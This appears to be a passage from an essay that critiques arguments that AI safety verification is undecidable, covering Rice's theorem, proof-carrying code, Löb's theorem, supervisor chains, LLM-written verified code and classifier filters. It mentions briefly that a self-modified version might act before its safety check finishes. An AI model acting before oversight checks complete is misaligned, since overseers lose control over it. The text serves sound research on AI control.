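In this argument, self-modification is a computable rule $\Phi$ that turns each program $x$ into its next version, $\Phi(x)$. The rule depends only on what $x$ computes. It makes at least one safe program unsafe, and it turns a program that never halts, which counts as unsafe, into another unsafe program. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every $x$ whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ have the same safety status. This follows from Rice's theorem, because having the same status is a semantic property of $x$.

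Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and determine whether its next version will be. This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, "safe" means halting on every input, and the next version gives the old version's answer on the input 0 but runs forever on all other inputs. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct. No algorithm can decide, however, whether the first version was safe.

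For some update rules, no algorithm can approve every update that preserves halting on all inputs and reject every update that doesn't. Suppose the next version treats the old version's output on 0 as the code number of a Turing machine, runs that machine on a blank tape, and then returns 0 whatever its own input. Even if we know that the old version halts on every input, the next version does so only if that machine halts, and no algorithm can decide this for every Turing machine.

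A system doesn't have to accept every harmless update, though. Suppose it installs a new version only when a checker has confirmed a proof that the version is safe and leaves the checker and the installation procedure unchanged. If the first version is safe, all later ones are too, by induction. The system's behaviour can still change with every update, contrary to Gumbau Mezquita's claim that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification. For example, a shop could replace its support agent's language model every week while keeping the controller that limits refunds.

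The paper discusses this approach under the name *proof-carrying code*, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the checker stays fast. The drawback is that the system has to forgo safe updates that have no manageable proof. Gumbau Mezquita also agrees that the theorem doesn't apply if a system may make only certain kinds of changes to itself. The paper also raises the concern that a new version might act before the check has finished, but a system can avoid this by waiting for the result.

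Verification is harder when the new version will itself act on proofs. The old version could try to reason that its successor acts only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, because if it proved $\Box P \to P$ for every $P$, it would prove every $P$, including false ones. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. Keeping the checker outside the system helps, because people can decide to trust the checker's axioms on grounds that the system can't prove for itself.

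### From one finite system to all of them

Melo's team pointed out that alignment is decidable for a system that always halts and has finitely many possible inputs. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this holds for one fixed system, but a system that rewrites itself might end up in any finite configuration, so a guarantee would have to cover them all. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list every logical sentence that is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that considering only finite machines doesn't help.

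Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about arbitrary sentences, but many particular sentences have a proof that covers every finite case. Gumbau Mezquita uses chess, which has about $10^{44}$ positions, as an example of a finite system too large to check exhaustively. But we can prove in one line that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one on a board of any size, because every diagonal move keeps it on the same colour.

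The guarantee also doesn't need to cover all finite configurations. If we know that a system will never have more than some fixed amount of memory, only finitely many configurations remain, so the question is decidable, though answering it by search often takes too much computation.

### How capable a checker has to be

Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervising one AI with another leads to an endless chain of supervisors, because an adequate supervisor must be at least as general as the system it supervises and so needs a supervisor too. Any weaker verifier, on this argument, inspects only a finite part of a system's behaviour and can miss violations in the rest.

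A tester can only try finitely many inputs, but a verifier that reads code can cover infinitely many at once. For example, a short proof shows that `return 2 * x` returns an even number for every whole number x. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. The core of HOL Light, a proof assistant that mathematicians have used for very long proofs, has fewer than 500 lines of code. It only has to check that each step follows from the rules, however complicated the program being verified.

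Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about chains of supervisors assumes that each supervisor rewrites itself. A proof checker does not need to, so the chain can end at a small, fixed checker that people can read. They still have to trust its axioms, the compiler and the hardware.

Checking a finite computer's states one by one takes a much larger computer, but a proof can be far smaller than the number of states it covers. Melo and colleagues therefore make a similar mistake about size when they write that ascertaining a property of a finite computer takes a much larger one, which in turn needs a larger one still.

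The argument about supervisors is stronger when there is no formal property to prove. Gumbau Mezquita discusses proposals in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, for instance by debating each other. To judge whether legal advice is honest, a supervisor has to understand the law and the client's situation, which a 500-line program can't do.

### Writing code together with its proof

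Requiring a proof for every program or update is practical only if someone can supply the proofs. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf language models formal specifications and had them write code with proofs that a verifier could check. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier fills in many proof steps automatically; 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust; and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between the languages, so the figures are only a rough comparison of the languages' difficulty.

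More recent agents do well on narrower tasks, such as R2C2's proofs about Rust translations of C programs. These results concern short programs, and failures do little harm because the checker rejects wrong proofs. The results suggest that language models could write controllers and filters and prove properties of them, but they don't show that a model can prove anything comparable about its own weights.

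A proof also shows only that an agent meets its specification. For example, a support agent that escalates every case satisfies all three of the shop's rules, even though nobody wants that behavior. The language model and the checker may both fail to detect this problem, so a person still has to read the specification.

### Requirements that resist formal statement

Most of these arguments take the specification for granted. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that people can state perfectly reliable control strategies in a programming language, and their proof represents harm as a single instruction. A real agent would cause harm through ordinary actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, and whether an action is harmful depends on who receives it and what happens next. Melo and colleagues assume a computable judge and say that defining it is the main practical difficulty with their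 filter.

Yao gives two reasons why a fixed definition of safety may not be enough. More capable systems meet situations that the people who wrote the definition didn't foresee, and groups of people disagree about what counts as safe. This argument is persuasive for broad requirements such as "do no harm", but less so for narrow ones, since a shop's rule of "at most one refund per order" doesn't become harder to state when the shop uses a better language model.

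People can often judge whether a system meets a requirement that they can't write as a formula, such as the rule that a reply must not mislead the customer. Even a device that solved the halting problem wouldn't help with this rule, because it could only answer formally stated questions.

A developer can instead train a classifier on examples of misleading replies and use it to filter replies. Melo and colleagues cite Constitutional Classifiers, which block harmful outputs of language models, as a practical example. We can prove that every reply the customer sees has passed the classifier, but we have to test the classifier to find out how many misleading replies it lets through. The test result holds only for customers and messages like those in the test.
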